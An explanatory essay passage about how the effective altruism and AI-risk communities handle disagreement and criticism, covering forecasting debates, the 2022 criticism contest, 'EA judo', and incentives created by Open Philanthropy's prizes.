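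The question being debated may have mattered more. How to divide money and effort is a matter of degree, so each person could move a little without giving up a whole worldview. The first debate depended on how an all-powerful ruler would behave, which has no close historical precedent. The Forecasting Research Institute chose its participants because they strongly disagreed, and asked them to predict the rest of the century. Herd and cousin_it already shared the aim of reducing AI risk.

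The results are also hard to compare. The institute recorded everyone's estimates before and after, while Herd and cousin_it published their final statements and their own judgement that they had converged. A pair who quarrelled halfway through might never have published anything. One LessWrong member has complained that attempts at dialogue between people with different strategies usually end in frustration.

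### Too little attention to criticism, or too much

Paying for criticism does not commit anyone to act on it. *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* praised the organisers of the 2022 contest for offering money for public criticism, but urged readers to notice what the organisers would not reward. Another EA Forum writer thought most of the winning essays were not criticism of effective altruism. Bates's essay, for example, suggested ways for effective altruists to do their calculations better.

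Michael Nielsen, a runner-up, described a habit he called "EA judo". When an outsider makes a valid criticism, effective altruists reply that acting on it would make the movement more effective, so the criticism only strengthens the case for effective altruism. The judges gave him $5,000, and several of them began using the phrase. They may have accepted his point, or their response may itself have been an example of EA judo.

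Another runner-up, Haydn Belfield, warned that well-meaning people working on AI might convince themselves that they were in a race with an unsafe opponent. Four years later, Shaya Zarkesh made much the same complaint about Anthropic. A prize evidently does not make people heed a warning, though Anthropic had not run the contest and had no duty to follow its winners' advice.

An organisation could show that it takes criticism seriously by stating its beliefs beforehand and reporting afterwards whether they changed. Before its contest, Open Philanthropy published the range of its judges' estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe if human-level AI arrived by 2070, about 5% to 50%. It does not seem to have published their estimates afterwards, although readers asked.

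Others, including Holly Elmore, object that the community can prize criticism too much. In a comment on *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming* (2022), which first described the plans for that year's contest, Chris Leong wrote that the main challenge would be encouraging good criticism without encouraging bad. Criticism takes time to answer, and it falls most heavily on people who do things in public. Elmore, for example, organised a protest and had to answer for a mistake in her press release. Fewer people will want to run projects if finding faults earns as much respect.

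Prizes can also lead people to exaggerate their doubts. All six of Open Philanthropy's winning entries were broadly more sceptical of AI risk than its judges were, so a future entrant might see an advantage in playing down the danger. That would be preference falsification in the opposite direction. Offering equal prizes for the best case on each side would reduce this incentive but do less to help the outnumbered side.
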